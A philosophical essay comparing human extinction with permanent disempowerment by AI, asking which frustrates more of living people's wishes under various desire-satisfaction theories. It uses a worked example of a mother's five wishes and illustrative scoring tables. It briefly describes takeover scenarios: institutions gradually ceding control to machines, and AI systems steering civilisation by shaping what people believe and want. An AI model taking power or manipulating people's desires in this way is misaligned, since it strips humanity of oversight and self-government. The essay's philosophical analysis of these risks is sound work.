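# Extinction or Disempowerment by AI: Which Frustrates More of What Living People Want?

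## What is being compared, and how can an outcome be bad for people by frustrating their wishes?

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence worry about two outcomes in particular. In one, AI causes human extinction. In the other, people survive but permanently lose control over their common future because machines make the decisions that shape it. Writers on AI risk often call both outcomes "existential catastrophe", and one large survey of AI researchers asked about them in a single question. But a person could care much more about avoiding one than the other. Which is worse for the people now alive depends partly on what makes anything bad for a person. One common answer in philosophy and economics is that a life goes badly to the extent that the person does not get what they want. On this view, the worse outcome is the one that would leave more of living people's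 wants unfulfilled.

### The two outcomes

Extinction is easy to define. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the word only to the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. A disaster that killed billions but spared a few thousand would not count, nor would universal infertility while anyone was still alive. The case to picture is one in which everyone, including children, dies within a short time and nobody comes after them.

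Disempowerment takes longer to define, because people can lose power in several ways. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination is illegitimate power to get people to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach who runs the team's training with the players' consent, and for their good, has power over them without dominating them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things that seem worth doing. Disenfranchisement is the loss of whatever influence humanity would otherwise have over the decisions that shape civilisation.

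Humanity could lose control of its future with little harm to people's daily lives. For example, a rich AI system might hire people on good terms and keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Conversely, a single human dictator of the whole world would leave almost everyone powerless, but humanity would not count as disenfranchised in this sense because a human would still be in control.

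This report compares extinction with permanent disenfranchisement. In comfortable disempowerment, people are safe, healthy and well provided for, but have no effective say in where their civilisation goes. Harsh disempowerment adds incapacitation, so that people also lack what they need for a tolerable life. How disempowerment ranks against extinction depends heavily on which form is meant. A harsh enough version could be worse than death on almost any theory of what is good for people, but the theories differ on the comfortable version.

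Bales also describes a much milder case, in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. This might happen because the systems care a little about people, or because people have weapons that make the Earth not worth fighting for. Humanity would have no say in most of what civilisation became. Some would deny that this is disempowerment, and for most purposes it seems better to set the case aside, because people who still run their own affairs have kept most of what they usually mean by "control".

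Sienicki and Sienicki give a definition that fits the stronger case. Humanity is permanently disempowered when it has lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Even a large and prosperous population can be disempowered in this sense. The definition is fairly demanding, since people can keep meaningful influence without supervising every machine or understanding every part of the infrastructure, as long as they can set important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements through working institutions. A country that hands its power grid to software it could still replace has delegated a task without losing its agency. The comparison with extinction assumes that disempowerment is permanent, though this is hard to prove, because a long period of powerlessness does not show that no way back exists.

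People could become disempowered even if no AI system seeks power. States, firms and markets have served people's interests partly because they could not run without people. If machines outcompete people in labour, decision-making, art and even companionship, institutions will depend on people less and can gradually stop doing what people want. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar process in which people delegate more and more tasks to machines. Each handover looks reasonable because the machine does the task better or more cheaply, but together the handovers weaken the institutions through which people could object. Parliaments and elections might continue without affecting anything important.

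### Pleasure, wishes and lists of goods

Philosophers use "well-being" for how well a life goes for the person living it. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), they have usually sorted theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, and that their value does not come from being wanted or enjoyed. Desire theorists hold the preference-satisfaction account, on which a life goes better when what the person wants comes about and worse when it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces this view's current popularity to welfare economics. Economists turned to preferences, which people reveal through their choices, because pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to measure.

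The standard form of the account, as Heathwood sets it out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), gives more weight to stronger desires. It is less settled whether it matters how long a person has held a desire. Desire theorists also disagree about how to judge a whole life. Some add up the satisfactions and frustrations in it, while others consider which whole life the person most wants to lead. These methods can give different results, because people sometimes prefer a life that contains less satisfaction in total. So the sum of a person's satisfactions and frustrations could favour one AI outcome even if the person, comparing the two futures as a whole, would choose the other.

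On the standard form of desire theory, a wish is frustrated if the thing wished for does not happen, even if the person never finds out or feels anything. This differs from disappointment, which is a feeling that may or may not follow. Heathwood gives the example of a spouse's affair: someone strongly averse to being cheated on might never learn of it, and many people would still say that the affair harmed them. Some desire theorists disagree and count only what enters a person's awareness.

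Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, is usually used to distinguish this account from hedonism. The machine gives its users whatever experiences they value most, for life, without their knowing that they are plugged in. Someone who wants to write a great novel gets the experience of having written one, but there is no novel. A hedonist has trouble explaining what is missing, while a desire theorist can easily explain that the person wanted the novel itself. Hedonists reply that people may be reluctant to plug in only because they have learned to value things other than pleasure for their own sake, since pursuing those things brings them more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved.

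Comfortable disempowerment is a similar case. Suppose it goes as smoothly as it could. Nobody is hungry or ill, people spend their days on things they enjoy, and they still hold elections, though the results change nothing. A hedonist can find little wrong with this. Some people would notice their loss of power and feel humiliated or bored, which counts for a hedonist, but a well-run society might keep those feelings rare. Extinction would deprive everyone of all the pleasure of their remaining years, so a hedonist will say it is far worse.

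On a desire theory, how bad disempowerment is for people depends on what they wanted. If they wanted human beings to be in charge, disempowerment frustrates that desire, even if they enjoy their lives and sincerely believe that their votes count. The loss may be large, but someone who never cared who ran the world loses nothing, on this account, when machines take over. So ranking disempowerment against extinction requires evidence about what people want and how much they want it.

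A list theorist's verdict depends on which goods are on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions autonomy as a candidate, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. But that is a personal good, and a person under comfortable machine rule might choose their friends, work and religion as reflectively as anyone does today. To find a serious loss in comfortable machine rule, a list theorist would probably have to add collective self-government as a separate item and defend it.

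The main objection to desire theories is that they get the order of explanation wrong. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be good to do, and wanting it doesn't make it good. If that is right, a widespread wish for self-government is at most a sign that self-government is good for people, and the argument should be about whether it is. Heathwood lists this among many objections but still counts the desire theory among the leading theories of well-being. The theory is appealing because it is hard to see how something could be good for a person who is, and always will be, completely indifferent to it.

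### Whose wishes, and compared with what

The comparison covers only the wishes that living people hold now. The absence of people who would have been born had humanity survived, however many, counts only to the extent that living people want there to be later generations. The comparison also excludes wishes that people would acquire later, which matters most for disempowerment. Bales notes that AI systems might steer civilisation indirectly, by shaping what people believe and want. Even if everyone alive in 2080 is delighted with machine rule, a wish held today that humans go on governing themselves will have been frustrated.

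Counting only present wishes would be a poor full theory of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an angry adolescent whose mother forbids him to go to a nightclub, and who at that moment wants to shoot himself to get back at her. Getting what he wants would not be best for him. The restriction makes more sense for the narrower question of what people alive today could lose, judged by what they want now.

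Considering only existing people is not unusual, but studies can measure outcomes in different units. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) examines when building superintelligence would be best for people who already exist, and measures outcomes in years of life weighted by their quality. Since everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway, accepting even a high probability of catastrophe for a chance of much longer and better lives is often the better choice in its models. This measure would include the years a mother's children lose, as losses to the children, but not her wish that they grow up or her wish that the human race outlast her. A count of wishes includes both, so the two methods may give different answers about how bad extinction is for the living and how it compares with other outcomes.

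Both outcomes also need a baseline for comparison. Bales defines disenfranchisement relative to the influence that humanity would otherwise have, so the matching baseline is a future in which people survive and keep the patchy control they have now. Even a majority in a democracy cannot reliably get a particular company to switch off a particular data centre, so it would be unfair to compare machine rule with a world in which humanity gets whatever it votes for. The baseline should also include the same advanced technology. Otherwise comfortable disempowerment would get credit for cures and wealth that people could have had while in charge of the same machines.

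The ranking of the two outcomes does not depend on the choice of baseline. Let *B*, *E* and *D* be the total satisfaction of a person's wishes in the baseline, under extinction and under disempowerment. The loss from extinction is *B* − *E*, and the loss from disempowerment is *B* − *D*. The first loss minus the second is *D* − *E*, whatever *B* is. The ratio of the losses does depend on *B*, so the choice of baseline affects any claim that one outcome is several times as bad as the other.

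### A parent with five wishes

Take a 40-year-old woman with two young children and a half-written book. She wants:

- to go on living;
- her children to grow up and thrive;
- humanity to continue;
- people to govern themselves;
- her own work to be finished and read.

The table below uses the standard definition of frustration, which allows a wish to be frustrated after the person who held it has died. That is disputed, and so is the claim that the fulfillment of all five wishes matters to that person's own good.

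| Her wish | Extinction | Comfortable disempowerment | Harsh disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| To go on living | Frustrated | Satisfied | Unclear |
| Her children grow up and thrive | Frustrated | Unclear | Frustrated |
| Humanity continues | Frustrated | Satisfied at first, later unclear | Unclear |
| People govern themselves | Unclear | Frustrated | Frustrated |
| Her work is finished and read | Frustrated | Unclear | Unclear |

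Most of the uncertainty about comfortable disempowerment comes from how much each of her wishes includes. Her children will grow up healthy, but whether they thrive depends on whether she takes thriving to include having some say in the world or doing work that somebody needs. She can finish the book, but few people may read it if machines write millions of better ones. Humanity survives, at least at first. However, Bales points out that disenfranchisement removes a safeguard against extinction, because the people who care whether humanity continues no longer make the decisions.

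Counting cells would favour comfortable disempowerment, since extinction plainly frustrates four of her wishes and comfortable disempowerment one. But a count treats all five wishes as equally strong and each as either wholly satisfied or wholly frustrated. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a real person.

The cell for self-government under extinction is odd because it depends on what exactly she wants. If she wants there to be people who govern themselves, extinction frustrates that wish as thoroughly as machine rule does, since the dead have no influence over anything. Extinction would then frustrate every wish that comfortable disempowerment plainly frustrates, and others too. But her wish may instead be an aversion, a wish that something not happen. She may want her children and their descendants never to live under the rule of machines. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire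 Satisfactionists*, asks what the corresponding bad is if getting what one wants is good. One possible answer is the absence of what a person wants, and another is the presence of what they are averse to. Extinction brings the absence of self-governing people, but it leaves nobody for machines to rule. If she mainly has the aversion in mind, disempowerment frustrates a wish that extinction does not, and the ranking depends on how strong that wish is compared with the other four.

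## Do wishes about humanity, one's children and self-government count towards a person's own good?

Only two of the mother's five wishes, to go on living and to have her book read, are plainly about her own life. If the other three don't count towards her own good, extinction harms her about as much as any early death would, and comfortable machine rule may not harm her at all.

### The stranger on the train

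The simplest desire theory counts every wish a person has towards their own good. Parfit (1984) called this the Unrestricted Theory in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, and argued against it with an example. You meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, feel sympathy and strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without your ever hearing about it. On the Unrestricted Theory, the recovery makes your life go better. Parfit thought this implausible enough to reject the theory.

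Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, changes the story so that you keep the wish all those years and the news reaches you. The recovery still doesn't seem to benefit you, so the trouble doesn't seem to be your ignorance. The "scope problem" of the title is that people want many things, many of them well worth wanting, that seem to lie outside their own welfare. A few philosophers keep the Unrestricted Theory and accept the odd result that the recovery benefits you, but most look for a condition that a wish has to meet before it counts.

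The story matters for the comparison because a wish that humanity continue looks a lot like a wish about strangers, most of whom don't exist yet.

### Four conditions a wish might have to meet

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argues that self-sacrifice would be impossible if a person's self-interest were whatever they most want when they have all the facts. A father who knowingly dies to save his children would then have done what was best for himself. Overvold's solution is to exclude some of the father's motives. On Overvold's account, an act is in someone's self-interest if and only if they would most want to perform it when (a) they are fully aware of the features and outcomes of every alternative, and (b) they are moved only by rational desires for, and aversions to, things that logically could not obtain at a given time unless the person existed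 at that time.

So a wish for *p* passes only if "*p* at time *t*" entails "this person exists at *t*". A wish to eat a good meal tonight passes, and a wish for the stranger's recovery fails. My wish that people be reading my book in 2050 also fails, even if I am alive then, because their reading it does not entail that I exist at that time.

Parfit's own replacement, the Success Theory, counts all of a person's preferences about their own life, even if the person never learns whether they were fulfilled or dies before the matter is settled. Parfit admitted that it may be unclear what "about their own life" excludes, but he did rule out rephrasing any wish as a wish about oneself, for example by wanting "to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well". He compared this to the sense in which he changes Confucius by cutting his own cheek while shaving, because it becomes true of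 Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut. This doesn't affect Confucius, and an event hardly affects a person who is connected to it only by a description of this kind.

Other philosophers focus on what people are trying to do. *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* by Portmore describes the Achievement View, on which achieving one's goals can add to one's welfare, beyond any good that comes from the goal's object or the work itself. Portmore argues that a goal matters more to a person's welfare the more they have sacrificed for it, however hard or easy the work was. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) defends a related approach on which it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships that they strongly and stably identify with. The Achievement View is compatible with other things contributing to welfare, but a strict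 version that counted only a person's aims would exclude every wish they do nothing about.

Barrett's condition is the most permissive of the four. It counts a wish if the person wants the thing for their own sake. On this account, a desire involves a person, an object, a strength and a target, the one for whose sake the person wants the object. A father might want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and she may well resent it if it is for his. Some desires, such as a wish for beauty in the world, have no particular target.

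One worry is circularity, since wanting something for someone's sake may just mean wanting it because it is good for them. Barrett replies that we can want something for a person's sake without thinking it is good for them. A parent can tell a happily debauched adult son, "I want you to be a better person, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off."

The table applies the four conditions to the mother's wishes.

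| Her wish | Overvold: her existence is part of what she wants | Parfit: about her own life | Only aims count | Barrett: wanted for her own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To go on living | Counts | Counts | Only as a means to her aims | Counts |
| Her children grow up and thrive | Fails, but bringing them up counts | Fails, but being a successful parent counts | Counts as far as she is raising them | Usually counts in part |
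| Humanity continues | Fails | Fails | Fails unless she works for it | Usually fails |
| People govern themselves | Fails, but taking part counts | Fails, but taking part probably counts | Counts if she is politically active | Counts in part |
| Her work is finished and read | Finishing counts, having readers fails | Counts | Counts | Counts |

### Children

A mother's wish for her children to thrive can fail at least one of these tests. This may seem absurd, but Parfit defended it with two stories about an exile who can never hear from his children again. In the first, an avalanche kills one of his children. He wanted their lives to go well, but on the Success Theory the death is not bad for him. In the second, he had tried to give his children a good start, but their lives go wrong partly because of his mistakes. The education he chose leaves one of them unemployable, and another becomes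 a petty thief. That is bad for him even though he never learns of it, because he badly wanted to be a successful parent and he wasn't one.

Death by AI looks more like Parfit's avalanche, since the children don't die of anything their mother did wrong in raising them. But unlike Parfit's exile, she is halfway through bringing up young children, and extinction stops something she is doing with her own life. That loss counts under Parfit's condition, and also under Overvold's, because she can't raise anyone at a time when she doesn't exist.

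Overvold also argued that things that fail his test can still affect a person's welfare through things that pass it, such as their happiness. A mother whose child dies, for example, will usually be miserable for years, and her aversion to that misery counts. This does not apply to sudden extinction, because nobody is left to grieve.

Barrett's condition fits how parents talk. A mother can sensibly say "Please wear a helmet for me" because she wants her child to be all right for her own sake as well as the child's. So some version of her wish passes every test, though perhaps at less than full strength. If two thirds of her concern is for the child's sake and one third for her own, only that third counts towards her own welfare.

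The conditions also give different results for comfortable disempowerment. Suppose a mother's children grow up healthy but idle because machines have left them nothing useful to do. She raised them well, so her life contains no failure under the Success Theory. She may still lose something on Barrett's account, if she wanted useful lives for them partly for her own sake.

### Self-government

A bare wish that people govern themselves has no better claim to count towards a person's own good than the wish about the stranger, since she might have it about a distant country whose politics will never affect her. But most people probably want to belong to a people that governs itself. Taking part in self-government at a time requires existing at that time, so this wish passes Overvold's test.

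The wish for self-government seems to be about her own life in Parfit's sense, because something happens to her when machines take over. It is not the Confucius trick again, where a new sentence merely becomes true of her. Her vote loses whatever effect it had, officials no longer answer to her, and nobody with power needs to persuade her of anything. One could object that she was one voter among millions and had almost no influence, so her own position barely changes. That is a fair point about influence, but people also seem to care about being members of the group that decides. A juror has a stake in the jury's being the body that decides, even when the other eleven would have reached the same verdict without her.

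Under Overvold's condition, membership makes the wish count towards her own good only as far as it concerns her own lifetime. Her aversion to living under machine rule meets the condition, since she can't live under it without existing. Her aversion to her great-grandchildren living under it does not, and it probably fails Parfit's test too, unless she worked to keep them free. So anyone who uses an aversion on behalf of descendants to show that machine rule is worse for people than extinction needs a theory of welfare broad enough to count that aversion.

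### Humanity

Membership helps much less with the wish that humanity continue. As a member of the human species, the mother could say that she wants to belong to a species that lasts. But if humanity dies out long after her death, all that becomes true of her is that she once belonged to a species that later died out, which is the same kind of fact as in the example of Confucius and the cheek.

For some people, the wish that humanity survive still counts towards their own good. A virologist who has spent thirty years trying to prevent pandemics has made human survival one of her aims, and on Portmore's view, the more she gave up for it, the more its failure matters to her welfare. For most people, who have not worked towards human survival in this way, Barrett's account makes the answer depend on whose sake they want humanity to continue for. If it is for the sake of future generations, or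 for no one's in particular, the wish does not count towards their own good, however strong it is.

Heathwood's example of sports fans is a reason to hesitate before excluding the wish for humanity's continuation altogether. Many fans want their team to win as strongly as they want most things in their own lives, and the team is part of who they are, so a win seems good for them. Neither Parfit's condition nor Overvold's allows for this, although a hedonist would count the fan's pleasure. If a team's success can matter to a fan's welfare, humanity's continuation can presumably matter to the welfare of someone who feels the same way about humanity. Heathwood says that the problem of remote desires still has no generally accepted solution. It seems reasonable to count the wish towards the welfare of people who identify with humanity or work for its continuation, but a mistake to give it full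 weight for everyone who would endorse it in a survey.

### The existence value of a species

Environmental economists have a related problem. They use "existence value" for the value people place on something's existing, whether or not it will ever be of use to them. Someone may want the creatures around a deep-sea vent to survive although she will never see one. Stabell (2019), in *Existence Value, Preference Satisfaction, and the Ethics of Species Extinction*, argues that satisfying such a wish can be good for the person who has it, on the following conditions:

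- she wants the species to exist;
- it does exist;
- she knows that it does;
- her wish is "high grade", which means roughly that it is well informed, has not merely adapted to a lack of options and does not conflict with widely accepted moral standards.

In a footnote Stabell adds that the wish and its satisfaction must occur at the same time.

The awareness condition rules out any benefit to you in Parfit's example, because you never hear that the stranger recovered. In Barrett's version, you hear the news while you still have the wish, so the condition is met. Stabell would have to accept that the recovery benefits you, or add a further condition.

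Stabell also answers an objection from the philosopher Mark Sagoff, who argued that if people support conservation for disinterested reasons, they don't get the personal benefit that economists are trying to measure. Stabell replies that a person's reason for having a wish is separate from how its satisfaction affects them. I can want the creatures to survive for their own sake and still be better off when they do. But Stabell concedes that the benefit may be only indirect, and that satisfying such wishes can even involve a sacrifice of welfare.

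The reply to Sagoff carries over to humanity well enough, but Stabell's conditions don't, because people who care about a vent species can outlive it and know that it has gone, while no human being outlives humanity. Suppose the mother dies tomorrow, either alone in a car crash or along with everyone else. In both cases she stops wanting humanity to exist and stops knowing that it does. On Stabell's conditions, then, the end of humanity adds nothing to her loss unless she sees it coming.

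Under comfortable disempowerment she lives on, but if she wanted human self-government, she goes without it every year, even if clever management keeps her from noticing. So an account designed to explain what people lose when a species dies out would, when applied to their own species, count the loss of self-rule but not the extinction. One could drop the conditions about awareness and timing, but those conditions excluded the case of the stranger, and whether a wish can be frustrated after its holder dies is a separate dispute. Stabell also sets aside aversion and ill-being, so the account covers benefits that people miss out on and leaves open whether machine rule is a positive harm to those who dread it.

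### Wishes as claims on other people

So far a wish has mattered only as a sign of how well someone's life is going. But morality may also give people's wishes some weight when their own welfare is not at stake. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* defines preference utilitarianism as the view that satisfying preferences is good in itself and that people should maximise it. Peter Singer, in *Practical Ethics* (1979), held that it is wrong to act against anyone's preference unless opposing preferences outweigh it. R. M. Hare argued that people who think morally must give equal weight to the equally strong preferences of everyone their decision affects, as if they were going to be in each position themselves. Both philosophers also leaned towards preference accounts of welfare, but the moral arguments don't depend on that premise.

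Stabell's discussion of deep-sea mining shows how wishes can count as claims. Suppose a mine would supply copper for renewable energy but threaten a species of no known use. If many people strongly want the species to survive, that is a reason not to mine, even if losing it would make their own lives no worse. Stabell would weigh this reason among prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them, so this reasoning does not require utilitarianism.

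If wishes matter as claims, the stranger on the train is no longer a problem, because your wish for the stranger's recovery can give you a small say in the matter without the recovery making you any better off. All five of the mother's wishes then count, including the bare wish that humanity continue and the aversion on behalf of her great-grandchildren. But "extinction frustrates more of what people want" would no longer imply that extinction is worse for those people. People arguing about AI risk can easily confuse the two, for instance by using everyone's concern for future generations to show how much the living personally stand to lose.

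### Does a child's death count three times?

Ronald Dworkin raised an objection to counting wishes as claims. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. As The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy summarises it, a utilitarian should count your wish to be rich and mine, but not my wish that you be poor. Dworkin thought that kindly external preferences cause the same problem. He later imagined a community in which many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If the sum includes their wishes, Sarah gets more than her neighbours simply because more people love her. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) agrees that a utilitarian who counts Sarah's preference twice is morally inconsistent.

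Suppose an eight-year-old girl wants to live, with a strength of 10 on some scale, and each of her two parents wants her to live just as much. If she dies, the total loss is 30. If an orphan with the same wish and nobody who loves her dies, the total is 10. Counting this way seems to fail to treat the two children as equals. Extinction would lead to the same extra counting in almost every family on Earth, so its total could be inflated several times over.

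The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody's preference gets counted twice in such a sum. He argued that the parents' wishes are their own, so excluding them undercounts the parents. Dworkin answered that this would be right about votes, since someone who gives their vote to Sarah has none left for themselves, but that a parent who adds a wish about a daughter still has all their wishes about their own life counted in full. He also said that "double counting" was only a label for his real complaint, which was about equality.

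Both seem partly right, and Barrett's distinction helps to show how. Insofar as the parents' wish for their daughter to live is for their own sake, her death is a loss to three people and should count as three losses. Insofar as the wish is for her sake, they are supporting a claim she already has, and it is much less clear that her claim should get stronger as more people support it. Double counting is a problem only when someone adds up different people's wishes. A mother who asks which outcome would frustrate more of her own wishes can count her children's deaths without counting anything twice.

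Excluding external preferences entirely has awkward results in politics. Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, objected that in a large and varied democracy almost every law passes with their help, and many could not pass without them. Minimum-wage laws, for example, depend on the support of voters who are not low-paid and want a fairer distribution of income. Dworkin was willing to let people vote on such grounds. He expected them to vote for foreign aid, or for conservation for later generations, because they thought it just. But he rejected treating the number and strength of those convictions as evidence of what justice requires. On his view, people who want humanity to survive should argue that it ought to survive, and their wanting it adds nothing to the argument. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* doubts one of his supporting claims, that a utilitarian who counts a Nazi's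 preference for a Nazi theory of justice falls into contradiction, because if that preference won, it would still win on utilitarian grounds.

Critics have also doubted that there is a clear line between personal and external preferences, and the wish for humanity to continue shows why. It is external on the dictionary's definition because it is about other people. Regan defines external preferences more narrowly, as preferences about how far other people's preferences should be satisfied. The wish does not clearly fit this definition, because a sum that covers only the living includes no wishes of people who have not been born. The mother's wish for her daughter to live partly repeats the daughter's own wish, but her wish for there to be people in the year 2300 repeats nobody's wish to be alive then.

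## If everyone is dead, whose wishes are frustrated?

Under comfortable disempowerment, it is easy to say who is worse off and when. The mother is alive in 2045 and wants people to govern themselves, and they don't. This is harder to say for extinction, because the event that stops her from getting what she wanted also kills her and ends her wants. A day later, her book has no readers and her children aren't growing up, but nobody is left who wants the book to be read or the children to grow up.

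Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it has come we don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) calls the difficulty of saying when death harms the person who dies the timing puzzle. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, separates the question of whether dying can be bad for the person who dies from the question of whether later events can be bad for them. One can coherently answer yes to the first and no to the second. Extinction raises both questions. If the mother dies in a car crash, her children may still thrive and people may still read what she wrote, but extinction ends her life and everything she hoped would follow it.

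### Frustration after death

The usual argument that people can be harmed after death relies on their wishes. Suppose Zed wants his relatives to cremate him and they bury him instead. On the desire-frustration account, which Heathwood traces through George Pitcher, Joel Feinberg and Steven Luper, the burial harms Zed because it frustrates a desire he had.

But when does the burial harm Zed? If it harms him when it happens, the harm falls on someone who no longer exists. Feinberg once replied that the true victims were Zed's interests, which could outlast him, but he later withdrew this because it treated each interest like "a little person in its own right". Dating the harm to the event also gives odd results for living people. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a new baseball fan who learns that the Dodgers played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won it. They lost, so if the harm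 occurs at the time of the event, the loss was bad for her in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

Most defenders therefore say that people are harmed while they still have the desire. If AI kills everyone in 2040, the mother is worse off today, because she is working on a book that will have no readers and raising children who will not grow old.

According to Pitcher, the future event only settles what was already true and doesn't cause a harm in the present. Heathwood gives the example of Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette but smokes another five years later. The later cigarette means that the earlier one was never her last, but it doesn't change anything in the past. Likewise, extinction in 2040 would make it true all along that the mother's wishes for 2050 were frustrated. Luper, in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, also accepts that nothing causally affects an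 earlier time, but holds that some events after our deaths are bad for us while we are alive.

Pitcher also denied that a harm has to change anything in the victim's body or mind. The example, as Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* retells it, is a parent whose daughter dies in India and who never hears of it. (Parfit's verdict on the avalanche was different, but the disagreement there was over subject matter and not over timing.)

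On this account, extinction frustrates the mother's wishes to live, to see her children grow up, to have readers and to have humanity continue. Comfortable disempowerment frustrates her wish for self-government. If she also wanted people to be free in 2150, it continues to frustrate her wishes after she has died of old age, so the long future counts on both sides of the comparison.

The best-known difficulty comes from Richard Brandt, who imagined a six-year-old son determined to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Brandt thought that someone planning for the boy's lifetime good could ignore this wish, presumably because the man of fifty won't care. Wishes about what happens after one's death are similar in that nobody still has them when the time comes.

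One reply is that the boy's wish, unlike Zed's, is conditional on his still having it when the time comes, just as I usually want a walk this afternoon only if I still feel like it then. But a stubborn boy might insist on the ride even if he no longer wants it at fifty, and Heathwood still finds it implausible that missing it would be bad for him. Another reply is that the boy changed his mind and the dead have not. Heathwood answers that we could ignore the boy's wish just as easily if he had lost it through a blow to the head.

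In both of Heathwood's variations, though, the man at fifty has other wishes about how to spend his birthday, and it makes sense to go by those. Extinction leaves no later self whose wishes could replace the earlier ones, so the roller coaster case seems weak evidence that the mother's wishes stop counting when she dies. It is still some evidence, because putting a man in a permanent coma on the ride wouldn't seem to do him much good either.

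### The concurrence requirement

To deal with changing desires, Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, counts a desire as satisfied only if what the person wants is the case while they want it. If I want fame today and get it tomorrow, when I no longer want it, my desire was not satisfied. Heathwood uses this concurrence requirement to explain why people don't benefit from getting things they stop wanting on arrival, such as a gadget from a late-night infomercial. On his view, the welfare in a life is the total intensity of the person's satisfied desires minus the total intensity of their frustrated ones.

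The requirement has the strange consequence that sudden extinction frustrates no wishes, not even the wish to stay alive. The mother is alive at every moment when she wants to be alive, and she wants nothing once she is dead.

Death can still be a disaster for her. Heathwood calls an event all-things-considered bad for someone if the life they would lead with it is worse than the life they would lead without it. If the mother would otherwise have lived to 85, extinction at 40 deprives her of 45 years of satisfied wishes, less whatever frustrations those years would have brought. So disempowerment frustrates more wishes here if even one person minds it, because extinction frustrates none, but extinction may well be worse for people.

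Let *E* and *D* again be the totals under extinction and disempowerment, leaving out the years before the takeover, which are the same in both. Then *E* is zero, and *D* is satisfaction minus frustration over the rest of her life under the machines. Disempowerment is worse for her than extinction only if *D* is negative. In the comfortable version, that would require an unusually strong wish for self-government, whose frustration outweighed everything else she got. In the harsh version, *D* could easily be negative.

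The requirement also excludes every wish about what happens after her own natural death. Her wish that there be people in 2300 no longer counts against extinction, and her wish that her great-grandchildren not be subject to machines no longer counts against disempowerment, since she would have been dead by then anyway.

Removing these wishes can change the ranking in either direction. Take a man of 88 who enjoys his days, doesn't mind who governs him, and dreads above all that his descendants will live under machine rule. If wishes count after death, disempowerment may be the worse outcome for him. Under the concurrence requirement, his dread about times after his death no longer counts, and extinction is worse because it takes away his last pleasant years. His sister wants humanity to last for ever, but she would hate machine rule so much that it would spoil every day she had left. The requirement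 removes the main reason extinction is bad for her, so disempowerment becomes the worse outcome.

Redescribing the long-range wishes does not make them count. If humanity will in fact survive until 2300, it is already true today that it will, and the mother wants this today, so her wish and its object seem to coincide. But by the same reasoning, tomorrow's fame would satisfy today's wish for it, which Heathwood's example rules out. The requirement that a wish and its object coincide rules anything out only if the object is taken to occur when the fame arrives or when the people of 2300 are alive.

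*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* adds the condition that the person be aware both that they want something and that the desire is satisfied. In this sense, people can be aware only of what is true, so a citizen under machine rule who happily believes that her vote counts gets no benefit from the belief. If frustration also required awareness, a well-hidden takeover would frustrate nobody's wish for self-government. It would deprive people only of the satisfaction they would have had from really governing themselves.

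### If only frustration counts

So far we have assumed that satisfying a wish is good and frustrating it is bad. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues for antifrustrationism, the view that a frustrated preference is bad but a satisfied one is exactly as good as no preference at all.

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, recounts Fehige's example of a woman called Kate. We paint the tree nearest Sydney Opera House red, then give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. She has one more satisfied wish, but it is hard to believe we have done her a favour. Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, quotes a similar thought from Peter Singer, who compared creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it to merely cancelling that debit. But Dietz also notes that introducing a friend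 to a hobby they will come to love does seem to benefit the friend.

The mother's wishes show where this disagreement affects the ranking. We give them invented strengths: 9 for staying alive, 10 for her children, 4 for humanity's continuation, 5 for self-government and 2 for her book. We assume that comfortable disempowerment frustrates only the wish for self-government. We also assume that this is a wish for self-governing people to exist, so extinction frustrates it too. The scores can be compared only within a row.

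| Theory | Extinction | Comfortable disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes count after death, and satisfaction is good | −30 | +20 |
| Wishes count after death, and only frustration matters | −30 | −5 |
| Wishes lapse at death, and satisfaction is good | 0 | +20 for each year she lives |
| Wishes lapse at death, and only frustration matters | 0 | −5 for each year she lives |

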